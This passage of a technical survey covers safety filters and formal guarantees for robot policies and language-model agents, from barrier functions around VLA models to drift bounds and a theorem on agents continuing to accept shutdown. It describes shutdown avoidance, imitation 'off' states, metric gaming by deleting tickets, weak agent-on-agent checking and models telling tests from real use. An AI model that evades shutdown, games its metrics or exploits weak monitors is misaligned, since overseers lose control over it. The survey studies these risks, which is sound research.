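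Suppose a robot's hand approaches a flat wall, h is the distance to the wall, and α is 10 per second. The filter then limits the speed towards the wall to 200 centimetres per second at a distance of 20 centimetres, 50 at 5 centimetres and 20 at 2 centimetres. If the policy keeps proposing 50 centimetres per second towards the wall and 20 along it, the filter changes nothing until the hand is 5 centimetres away. From there the distance shrinks as e^(−10t), so it is 0.7 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and never reaches zero. The filter doesn't change the motion along the wall.

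This works only if the hand can slow down as fast as the filter requires, which is 5 metres per second squared when the filter first acts. If the motors can slow it at only 2, the hand needs 6.25 centimetres to stop and hits the wall. A smaller α would make the filter act earlier. The step size also matters, as it does with NIVF. At 20 commands per second, α = 25 would let the hand move 1.25 times the remaining distance in one step and hit the wall.

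### A filter around a pretrained model

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a filter of this kind for existing vision-language-action models. At the start of a task, a separate vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds this object in the camera images, and depth measurements give points on its surface. AEGIS fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around these points and represents the gripper with another ellipsoid. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids.

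Their theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has picked the right object, the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper, and the ellipsoids start apart. The filter also uses a very simple model of the dynamics, in which the gripper's velocity is always 0.2 times the command. The method can violate the enclosure assumption because, to remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre. On a tall bottle, those points may well include the top of the neck, which can then stick out of the ellipsoid.

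The group tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, its own set of 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles. With the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes, up from 17.1% without it. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target object. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The corrections sometimes caused the kind of drift that makes imitation fail, by moving the arm to places that were rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, where the policy behaved erratically.

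Collisions remained in 31% of episodes despite the theorem. Hu and colleagues attribute them to perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) reran AEGIS and tested an extended filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard as it moves. An episode counts as a collision if the robot's actions move the hazard by more than a millimetre. The figures for moving hazards are averages over six conditions, including one where the hazard stands still.

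| | Still hazard: collision | Still hazard: task done | Still hazard: done without collision | Moving hazard: collision | Moving hazard: task done | Moving hazard: done without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Extended filter | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

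In the rerun, the collision rate for AEGIS was close to the original, and even with the better filter the robot finished cleanly only about half the time.

Better perception would not remove all the collisions. When Agarwal gave the extended filter the hazard's exact shape and position from the simulator, 14.4% of episodes still counted as collisions. The filter has no ellipsoids for the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximates how the forearm moves with the gripper. The collision measure is also strict, since in the moving-hazard test the simulator recorded contact between robot and hazard in only about half of the extended filter's collision episodes. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

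A moving hazard also weakens the proof. If the wall in the example advanced at 5 centimetres per second, a filter that used only the wall's current position would not prevent contact, because it would stop the hand at a distance of zero while the wall kept moving. The extended filter updates the hazard's position but has no term for its speed, so Agarwal treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

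Updating an obstacle's position still helps a great deal. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made obstacles move into the robot's way within 1.5 seconds. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, the collision rate was 76% without a filter, 71% with a filter that kept the obstacle's original position, and 27% with one that tracked all objects at every step. To tell the target from obstacles, their filter uses part of the policy's attention, the internal weights that show which areas of the image influence the action.

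### Verifying a small final stage

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), the large model condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons receives this list, together with readings from a simple safety sensor, and selects the action. This network is small enough to verify, so the researchers can test rules such as "if an obstacle is within 20 centimetres straight ahead, don't drive forward". To pass, a rule must hold for every list the large model could produce, so it holds even if that model completely misinterprets the images.

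The verification program divides the possible inputs into a certified part and a remainder. In the remainder, a run-time shield replaces any action that breaks a rule. In the certified part, the network breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the volume, with 99.99% confidence. As with Binny and colleagues' conformal test, this percentage is a share of the possible inputs, not of the inputs the robot actually meets.

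| Task | Inputs certified | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a disc in a square | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor driving, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor driving, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor walking | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

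Because these rules depend only on the current reading and action, a shield that checked every step would enforce them without any proof. The proof is useful mainly because it shows before deployment where the network follows the rules without help, and so how much the shield might interfere. Even rare interference can lower the success rate, which fell by 12 percentage points with the vision-language-action model when the shield changed only 1.13% of actions.

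Corsi and colleagues also ran a version on a real wheeled robot. With the shield, the robot had no collisions in 18 episodes, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without the shield. It succeeded 61.1% of the time in both cases. Having no collisions in so few episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

### Checking a plan in Lean

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a permitted set from avoiding one obstacle to the whole task. A language model writes a description of all valid movements rather than outputting one itself. The description is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs, and it expresses the goal, the laws of physics and the robot's limits as inequalities. A solver then searches for a movement that satisfies them all, and a verifier checks the result before the robot moves.

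The verifier represents uncertain quantities as intervals. Suppose the gripper squeezes a cup from both sides with a force of 5 newtons, the cup's mass is between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms, and the friction coefficient μ is between 0.3 and 0.5. The grip holds if the maximum friction, 2μ times the force, is at least the cup's weight. At the middle values, friction can supply 4.0 newtons against a weight of 3.5, so the grip holds. In the worst case, it can supply only 3.0 newtons against a weight of 3.9, so the verifier does not certify the grip, and the solver must find a firmer or different one.

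A certificate covers the inequalities as written. The group notes that a certificate doesn't show that the intervals contain the true values, that the robot follows its commands, that the inequalities hold between the checked points of the movement, or that real contact follows the chosen contact laws.

LEAP's task-success rates are high. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, it carried out only plans that Lean's proof checker had certified and succeeded in 73.8% of episodes, the best result in the comparison. Cases in which it found no acceptable plan count as failures. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, it reached 90.1%. On LIBERO-Pro, which rearranges familiar scenes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 48% of cases when it controlled the arm directly, 61.5% when it wrote Lean descriptions, and 95% when it could also make a second plan after seeing the result of the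 first. Much of the gain therefore came from replanning. These figures measure only task success, and Fan and colleagues report no collision rates that would allow a comparison with AEGIS.

The check can also evaluate movements from other sources. On a real robot, it correctly predicted the outcome of all 30 recorded movements, half of which had failed. It rejected 58 recorded demonstrations from a larger collection, mostly because of values outside the expected range or corrupt recordings. Video existed for 28 of the rejected demonstrations, all of which had completed the task.

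### Staying where the data are dense

NIVF and its successors try to guarantee good behaviour where there are no demonstrations. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) introduces models that instead keep the agent away from such places. These models start from the density P(s, a), which measures how common action a in state s is in the training data.

Simply forbidding rare actions is not enough, because a common action can lead to a state from which every continuation is rare. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares this to a drone that flies straight at a tree and is safe at every moment until it can no longer turn. A Lyapunov density model therefore looks at the whole future:

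G(s, a) = min over later actions of max over time of −log P

Since −log P is high where data are sparse, G describes the least familiar point that the agent will have to pass, even if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. For example, one action might have a density of 0.5 now but lead unavoidably to a density of 0.01, while another has a density of 0.2 and lets the agent stay at that density. G is 4.6 for the first and 1.6 for the second. If the agent has to keep the density above 0.1, G must stay below 2.3, so only the second action is allowed.

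If the density and dynamics are exact, the theorem guarantees that an agent within the limit can always find a next action that keeps it there, which is positive invariance again. With a learned G, the guaranteed density may fall over time. At a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in reinforcement learning, a limit of 0.1 drops to about 0.002 after 100 steps, even before allowing for other errors. Familiar states can also be unsafe, since the training data may contain accidents.

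Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a model of blood sugar control. With a loose limit the hopper fell over, and with a moderate one it reached its goal. With a strict limit it stood still, which is behaviour well represented in the data but doesn't complete the task. The size of the region in which the agent can stay among dense data also depends on how the data were collected. For a system that spirals outwards on its own, data from random actions leave only a tiny region, while recordings of a stabilising controller leave a large one.

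The two strategies differ most when someone pushes the robot into a state unlike those in its training data. NIVF still specifies which way to move, but every available action may violate the density limit.

Later work applies the idea to camera images. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) trains a filter that steers away from unfamiliar states, but the paper states that the filter cannot guarantee invariance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead uses a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed picture of the scene changes after each action. The method uses this model to compute which actions still leave a way to avoid failure. It can therefore filter for hazards such as spills, which are hard to describe with a formula.

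A world model can make wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a car whose training data never show it entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicts the result of driving in, the car jumps to a safe place in the next predicted image, so the filter permits the action. To prevent this, the researchers train several networks to predict the next state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. In tests on a real robot arm, this filter helped a person play the block-stacking game Jenga without toppling the tower. They set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter flags familiar situations, but not that it detects unfamiliar ones.

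*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains why learned failure detectors also work poorly in the barrier condition. A classifier typically gives nearly the same value everywhere outside the forbidden region and a very different one inside. If h were 1 everywhere in front of the wall and −1 beyond it, dh/dt would be zero until contact, so the filter would not slow the hand as it approached.

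### When no action is permitted

If a training constraint cannot be satisfied, the engineer finds out before the robot moves, but a filter's constraints can become impossible to satisfy in the middle of a task. Suppose two objects close in on a hand from opposite sides, each at 5 centimetres per second, and the filter receives their speeds as input. With α = 10, it requires the hand to back away from each object once that object is less than half a centimetre away. When both are that close, no velocity satisfies both conditions.

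Designers have chosen different responses. Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original action, so it gives no protection in the most constrained situations. Park and colleagues' system triggers an emergency stop, which is safer near a wall but doesn't help a hand with objects moving towards it. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses a slack variable to allow violations but penalise them by size. LEAP gathers more observations or revises its description, much as Goel and colleagues' policy stops when the demonstrations no longer determine the action.

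Corsi and colleagues' indoor rules can also leave the robot with no permitted action. The robot may not turn left or drive forward when an obstacle is within 20 centimetres on its left, and may not turn right or drive forward when one is that close on its right. In a narrow gap, these rules together forbid all three of its actions, which don't include stopping or reversing.

### When the filter and the policy disagree

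A filter changes the robot's movements but not the policy that produces them. If the filter deflects a forbidden movement, the policy may well produce it again at the next step. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the robot has to pick up an onion standing among bottles. The AEGIS filter kept pushing the gripper away from the bottles, and so also from the onion, until time ran out.

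They propose training the model on the filter's corrections. While the model controls the robot, the filter only records what it would have changed. They keep the corrections that seem useful, along with successful actions that needed none, and fine-tune the model on both. They collected these records on a single task and tested the model on ten, all with obstacles. Cost in the table measures the unwanted contact the robot caused.

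| | π0.5: success | π0.5: cost | π0 (older model): success | π0: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.0% | 47.8 | 47.5% | 10.6 |
| With AEGIS | 49.1% | 29.0 | 44.9% | 6.3 |
| Trained on corrections | 74.5% | 30.8 | 54.4% | 8.1 |

On SafeLIBERO the same filter had raised success, so its effect depends on the scene. It helps when collisions would spoil the task and hinders when the target is among the hazards. Training gives a better compromise on average, but the retrained model runs without a filter, so nothing limits what it does in an individual case. Its teacher also had exact positions from the simulator, which would be hard to get in a real kitchen.

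Several safeguards can also disagree with each other. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists the handling of contradictory commands from different layers as an open problem.

### Hazards that the safeguard doesn't know about

A filter protects only against hazards in its model. In 6 of 624 episodes, Agarwal's system gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name and then guarded a different object, even though all its calculations were correct.

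The simple sensor in Corsi and colleagues' design has blind spots too. It measures distance along 11 rays, 18 degrees apart. At 20 centimetres, neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart, so they can miss a thin table leg. On the real robot, the software also replaces a missing reading with the maximum distance of 3 metres. A glass door that reflects the beam away could therefore look like open space, and the verified network could drive the robot into it. The group also excludes hazards that depend on meaning, such as a glass placed too near the edge of a table.

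In LEAP, the language model writes the rules that its own plan has to satisfy, and the software adds none. If the model's rules leave out the glass of water beside the cup, Lean can certify a movement that knocks the glass over.

Constraints applied during training have the same weakness, but a filter is easier to correct. Once someone notices the missing hazard, they can add it to the filter without retraining the policy.

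## Agents that act through text and software

A software agent is a language model that runs in a loop with an ordinary program. The model writes text, the program carries out any commands in it, such as a database query or an email, and the results become part of the model's next input. This is a closed loop like a robot's, so it makes sense to ask whether it reaches a target or stays out of a forbidden set. A Lyapunov proof would need a state, a distance, known dynamics, a target, and a quantity that falls, which are all easy to write down for a hand moving over a table.

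### What each part of the proof would become

The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. For an agent that answers customers' emails, this includes the conversation, the agent's notes, the files it can change, the other programs on the same servers, and what the customers already know. Two identical conversations can lead to different results if a folder that the agent hasn't opened has different contents. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) makes the problem manageable by defining the state as a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the current reasoning step. A result about this state covers the model's reasoning but not the files.

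Distance is a bigger problem. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the simplest distance between two commands is the number of tokens in which they differ. Suppose a folder contains n reports, and the agent writes either "list reports" or "delete reports". The commands differ by one token, but after the first all n reports are still there, and after the second none are. Proofs that small errors have small effects need a constant C such that

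difference in outcome ≤ C × difference in command

If the difference in outcome is the number of files that differ, C must be at least n, and n has no upper limit. On a given computer, a valid C exists but is so large that the inequality still holds when a one-token error wipes the disk.

Measuring distance by meaning doesn't solve this. Language models represent a text as an embedding, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. But "delete report" and "delete reports" are close in meaning, and one may remove a single file while the other removes a thousand. *Limited Reasoning Space* assumes that a slight change in one reasoning step changes the next step only slightly. That may well be true of the probabilities a model computes, but the agent has to pick one token. If it always picks the more likely of two tokens, lowering the probability of "list"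 from 50.1% to 49.9% makes it pick "delete" instead. Discrete tokens do allow a bound in which imitation errors don't compound exponentially, but that bound already assumes the worst after the first mismatch.

The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state for each action. An engineer can find out exactly what a command does by running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer system. Outside the sandbox, the result depends on other users, software that changes without notice, and how people respond to what the agent writes. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a simpler loop, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Depending on the prompt, successive texts either drew together in the embedding space or kept moving to new parts of it. The paper notes that nobody can directly measure a contraction bound for such a model, although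 the observed texts suggest an effective rate. Even a proven contraction would show only that the texts become alike, and they could converge on a wrong answer.

A target for a software agent is usually a set of outcomes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines this set in a contract, and the valid outcomes can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. The contract also needs a procedure for grading each run. The grader can be wrong, because whether an email has resolved a complaint is a matter of judgement and can't be measured with a ruler like a hand's distance from the cup.

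### A quantity that falls on average

Lyapunov's argument does have a counterpart that needs no slopes or distances. Let V assign a number of at least zero to every state, and suppose that at every state outside the target set, the average value of V after the next step is lower by at least ε:

E[V(next)] ≤ V(now) − ε

Mathematicians call this a drift condition. If T is the number of steps until the agent first enters the target set, then

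E[T] ≤ V(start)/ε

Each step outside the target lowers V by at least ε on average. Since V starts at V(start) and can't go below zero, the agent reaches the target in at most V(start)/ε steps on average. A one-token change may still have an enormous effect, but the proof holds as long as V falls by at least ε, averaged over the model's possible outputs, at every state outside the target.

Suppose an agent starts with 12 open support tickets, and V is the number still open. At each step, the agent has a 60% chance of closing a ticket, and there is a 10% chance that an old ticket reopens. V falls by an average of 0.5 per step, so the expected time until the list is empty is at most 12/0.5, or 24 steps. The chance that it takes 240 steps or more is at most 10%, because otherwise the expected time would exceed 24 steps.

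The agent could also delete one ticket at every step. V then falls by 1 each time, and the bound drops from 24 steps to 12. If a single command deletes the whole list, V reaches zero in one step. The proof still holds in both cases, even though no customer has received an answer.

An engineer could block deletion, but the agent could still close tickets with useless replies. V could instead count the customers whose problem persists, so that closing a ticket would not by itself reduce V. But the program can't get that number from the ticket list, so someone would have to ask the customers, and the proof's reliability would depend on the accuracy of their answers.

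The condition also has to hold at every state outside the target. Suppose eleven tickets are routine and the twelfth needs a refund that the agent has no authority to grant. Once only that ticket is left, V stops falling and the agent never finishes, much as a hand stops at a false equilibrium. Success rates averaged over many tickets would hardly reveal this. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* counts a handover to a person as a valid outcome, which would remove the problem. The theorem also covers only the period until the list is first empty, so if new tickets keep arriving, a separate argument has to show that V stays low.

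In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) derive a bound of this kind for a language model that writes software for a verification program to check. The work passes through four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants (properties that stay true while the program runs) and having a solver complete the proof. Each attempt moves the work to the next stage with probability δ and otherwise leaves it where it is. The number of stages left, V, starts at 4 and falls by δ on average with each attempt, so the expected number of attempts is 4/δ, or eight when δ = 0.5.

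The result assumes that δ is the same at every attempt and that earlier failures don't affect it. The 90,000 trials in the paper are simulations with δ set between 0.1 and 0.9, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether a language model behaves this way. Real tasks differ in difficulty. If δ is 0.8 for half the tasks and 0.02 for the other half, its average is 0.41, which would imply an average of about 10 attempts. The true average is 102.5, because the hard tasks need 200 each. Dantas and colleagues recommend monitoring the success rate and resetting the model's context when that rate drops, which would help with a model that gets worse over time but not with a task it cannot do.

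*On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) also treats the loop as a random process with finitely many states. The model repeatedly proposes settings for a communication network, and the program keeps the best so far. The paper proves convergence even if the model sometimes hallucinates (produces confident but baseless output). But convergence alone puts no useful limit on the time this takes. If the model proposes the best settings once in a billion attempts, the program will need a billion attempts on average to find them.

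*TacoMAS* (2026) constructs a Lyapunov function for a team of language-model agents. The function counts the agents and connections one would have to add or remove to reach the nearest locally best team structure, and adds a term for the performance lost through the current division of roles. This gives a usable distance between teams, but an engineer couldn't compute it during a run without already knowing the best structures, and a locally best team may still be a poor one.

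An agent's remaining token budget falls whatever the model does. If every step uses at least one token and the program stops the agent at zero, the run has to end. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a system that divides a fixed budget among three agents for research, analysis and reporting. In 50 trials, the sum of their allocations never exceeded the total. One agent overran its own allocation, using 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the program halted it. A check that runs only between calls to the model can't stop the call in progress, so the real limit is the budget plus the tokens used by one more call. The guarantee covers cost and running time, but an agent can still do a lot of damage within 40,000 tokens.

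### Language models inside control loops

Control theorists have mostly studied a different arrangement, in which a language model supervises a physical machine. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an agent that may tune a controller's parameters, switch controllers, call outside tools, rearrange the software or change the goal while the machine runs. They assume that if the agent leaves everything alone, a Lyapunov function falls at a rate of at least γ. Each of the agent's freedoms uses up part of γ, and they prove stability if something is left over:

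γ > aρ + bη + cτ + (ln ν)/T + (ln μ)/S

Here ρ is the speed at which the agent changes the parameters, η is the speed at which it changes the goal or design, and τ is the total delay from sensing, reasoning and tool use. T is the average time between controller switches, each of which can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to ν. S and μ are the corresponding quantities for changes to the software's structure. The constants a, b and c describe how sensitive the Lyapunov function is to each effect.

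The inequality shows how a series of sensible decisions can destabilise a machine. An agent that always switches to the controller that currently looks best may switch too often for the machine to stay stable, even though each controller is stable by itself. One remedy is hysteresis, where the agent switches only when the evidence favours another controller by a clear margin.

In the simulations, γ is 0.609 per second. With slow parameter changes, a switch every 4 seconds and a delay of 0.03 seconds, the remaining balance is 0.217, and the machine settles. With fast changes, a switch every 0.4 seconds and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the balance is −4.662, and the motion diverges. At the simulated sensitivity, a quarter-second delay alone would use up all of γ, so a language model that takes several seconds to answer would probably be too slow.

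Eslami and Yu's figure for γ is also too high because they calculate it from the slower controller without the part of the dynamics that acts through the delay. With that part included, the motion's slowest component shrinks at only about 0.10 per second, even when the delay is zero. The Lyapunov function behaves like a squared distance, so it can fall at no more than about 0.20 per second. The stable example then has a balance of about −0.19, and the theorem doesn't certify it. The simulation converged anyway, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the same reason, a negative balance doesn't reliably predict instability, although Eslami and Yu suggest it does.

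Their most general theorem also has two requirements that conflict unless the controller's parameters and the goal are all zero. The Lyapunov function must be at least a multiple of the squared size of everything in the system, including the parameters and the goal, and it must keep falling while the parameters and the goal stay fixed. But if a parameter stays at a value other than zero, the function can't fall below some positive value. Measuring only the machine's state and the agent's memory would repair the theorem, much as their simpler theorem measures only the machine's state. The repaired theorem shows that the state and memory converge, but not that the parameters or the goal do.

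The simulations use systems with two state variables and include no language model. Eslami and Yu set errors in interpreting language to zero and acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for language models.

### Has anyone measured the error bound?

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey work on language models that supervise controllers, and they include the model's errors explicitly. The model chooses a setting θ, such as a target temperature, and a fast conventional controller carries it out. They write

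θ = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error, including any hallucination. They then treat δ as a disturbance. If the controller tolerates disturbances, a bound on δ also limits how far the machine ends up from where it should be, as with contracting systems. Du and Chan describe this as a template for design, which each application has to justify separately, and not as a theorem.

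Nobody has measured the bound in the general form the template needs. Du and Chan call this the field's most important open theoretical problem. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its own probabilities don't give the error rate. Conformal prediction can limit how often a planner errs in situations like those in its test data, but Du and Chan report that no current method uniformly limits the size of the error.

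The template requires only that the bound hold with high probability, which is a weaker condition over a long run than it may seem. If each call to the model has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the bound, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 calls will exceed it. The machine may recover from one bad temperature setting because the controller keeps running, but an agent that sends a bad payment has no underlying controller to reverse it.

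A program can impose a bound without measuring anything. If it accepts only thermostat settings between 15 and 25 degrees and the ideal is 20, δ can't exceed 5 degrees, whatever the model writes. The guarantee comes from the restriction, as with the action filters around robot policies. A range narrow enough to be safe may be too narrow to be useful, and an email has no obvious range.

Researchers have measured how often agents that work only with software break written rules. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) divides the rules into hard ones, which an agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly if it recovers within a set number of turns. The paper also defines a drift score between 0 and 1. By default, 60% of the score reflects broken rules and 40% reflects how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from a reference session.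 If drift arises at a constant rate and recovery removes a fixed share of it each turn, average drift settles at the amount arising per turn divided by the share removed. For example, if 0.02 arises per turn and recovery removes 10%, the average settles at 0.2.

This is a stability result, but it depends on the assumed recovery. The score also doesn't measure harm. With 20 equally weighted rules, breaking one raises the score by 0.03, whether the rule concerns politeness or deleting a database. The separate category of hard rules is meant to cover cases like the deletion.

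Their main experiment tested the common practice of having one agent check another. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to a second. When both were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks and their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. With the measured overlap, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the second agent adds almost no protection. Using a different model reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference.

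Bhardwaj and colleagues also derive a lower bound on reliability that doesn't assume the agents succeed independently. For a sequence of four agents, measuring joint success for more combinations of agents raised the certified reliability from about 25% to 41%. These bounds hold only for tasks drawn from the same distribution as the test tasks, a weakness they share with the conformal guarantees for robot policies.

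### When an agent continues to accept shutdown

One theorem about agents in general does address situations outside the tests. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will still accept it in a similar one. They focus on shutdown because an agent can't use power once it is off, which gives a power-seeking agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

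They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state, and a reward for each step. Some states are safe, such as those in which the agent is off, and the agent can't leave them. A policy is near-optimal if its expected reward is within ε of the best possible. An environment counts as safe with limits N and ε if every near-optimal policy reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, from any starting state.

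Their notion of similarity compares consequences, which avoids the difficulty of measuring distance between texts. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [c·|R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + (1 − c)·W]

where R is the reward, c is a weight between 0 and 1, and W is the distance between the two probability distributions over next states. One can picture each distribution as a pile of sand spread over the states. W is then the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving sand between two states costs their distance d. The definition refers to itself, but it has a unique solution. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

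According to the theorem, every safe environment has a δ above zero with the following property. If another environment is closer than δ to it, and that other environment's safe states are at least √δ away from all its other states, then every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average.

The condition on the safe states excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a state resembles being off except that one action gives a reward of 0.001 and a one in 1,000 chance of returning to activity. With c = 0.1, its distance from the real off state is at most about 0.01. By this measure the two states are almost identical, but an agent in the near-off state will on average be active again after 1,000 steps. Software has many such states. For example, a process that a scheduled task will restart next year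 looks much the same today as one that has ended.

They prove that an environment with an imitation off state can be arbitrarily close to a safe one even though its best policies never shut down. In their construction, every route that used to lead to the real off state leads to the imitation, so no policy can reach the real one. This in effect replaces the off switch, so the agent hasn't chosen to deceive anyone. If both states were available, the agent might prefer the imitation for its slightly higher reward, but policies close enough to the best could choose either.

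The measure also ignores anything that affects neither present nor future rewards. If the reward doesn't depend on whether files are deleted, an environment in which the agent destroys them can be at distance zero from one in which it doesn't. The theorem would still apply to shutdown, but it wouldn't guarantee that the files are safe.

Gunter and colleagues list other limits. An agent may resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it stops eventually. Adding a one in a million chance of accidental shutdown to every step makes any environment safe with N equal to a million, but that guarantee is too weak to reassure most people. The permitted change δ may be tiny, and the distance is hard to compute when there are many states. The theorem also requires a known reward that the agent pursues almost perfectly, and a trained agent may have learned a different goal.

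A second theorem covers a fixed policy such as a language model. The states are now embeddings together with facts about the world that the model can't see, and the actions are tokens. Unlike the effect of a command, the model's probabilities for the next token change at a limited rate as the embedding changes. This lets them bound the fall in the probability that the agent eventually shuts down. For small enough changes to the environment, the fall is less than

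g(1 + g) × (number of safe states) × (size of the change)

where g = 1/(1 − λ), and λ is a number below 1 that comes closer to 1 the longer the agent can keep running before it settles.

With λ = 0.99 and one safe state, the first two factors come to 10,100, so the size of the change has to be below about one millionth to keep the loss below one percentage point. That size includes the total movement of the embeddings multiplied by half the number of states and by the policy's sensitivity. With a million states and a sensitivity of 1, the embeddings may move by a total of about 2 × 10⁻¹², far less than rewording a question would move them. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too weak to use. They add that a more capable model will be better at telling tests from real use, which moves the embeddings further apart, though developers can at least measure that movement.

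### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Much existing work consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Perrier also proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to society, to let researchers specify where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others. For language models, the argument is a reason to prefer stochastic control, which aims for bounds that hold with high probability, to methods that require certainty.

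Perrier's worked example treats training as a control problem. The state is the model's list of weights, and each update changes them by a chosen amount plus noise. A safety score, such as one for toxic language, is a known weighted sum of the weights, plus noise. Standard methods then give the updates that keep the score near its target. The example shows how the mathematics would apply, but nobody knows such a sum for a real language model, where the effect of one weight depends on the others and on the input.

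Control theory's strongest point here may be that feedback can work even with a rough model of the system. Suppose each round of further training multiplies an AI's deviation from the intended behaviour by 1.2, and a correction after each round halves it. The deviation then shrinks by 40% per round, and it would still shrink if the factor were 1.9. But the correction works only on deviations that the tests detect, and at a factor of 1.2, an undetected deviation would grow more than sixfold in ten rounds.

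*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious programme that combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. For the support agent, the world model would have to cover customers as well as the ticket list, and the specification would have to rule out deleting customers' requests.

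Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough to turn a proof into a strong guarantee about what an AI system will do in it. The AEGIS filter for robot arms supports part of this objection, since collisions still occurred despite a theorem that ruled them out. But there were far fewer collisions with the filter than without it, so a proof about an imperfect model can still be useful.

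Dalrymple and colleagues state their guarantee relative to the world model and allow it to be probabilistic, so Dickson's objection doesn't refute the framework. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build a world model good enough for the cases that matter most. A model that accounts for every uncertainty would be safer to rely on, but the verifier might then reject every useful action, much as a filter with a wide margin can keep a gripper from reaching the object it has to pick up.

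Work from 2026 hasn't closed this gap. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for formal guarantees on language-model agents but concedes that its bounds hold only while their assumptions remain true in use. Those assumptions can fail if the environment moves outside the certified conditions or the model produces new kinds of plan. There is still no theorem on how much the guarantee weakens in such cases. Du and Chan suggest testing each command in a digital twin, a simulation that runs in step with the real system, which would catch errors that the simulation can reproduce.

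How serious the gap is depends on what the agent acts on. Du and Chan find that guarantees are strongest when a language model writes control software that conventional tools verify before use, and weakest when the model chooses actions directly. Code has exact rules, so a proof that a program never writes outside one folder can cover every input if the operating system and hardware work as specified. By contrast, proving that an email won't mislead its reader would require a model of the reader.
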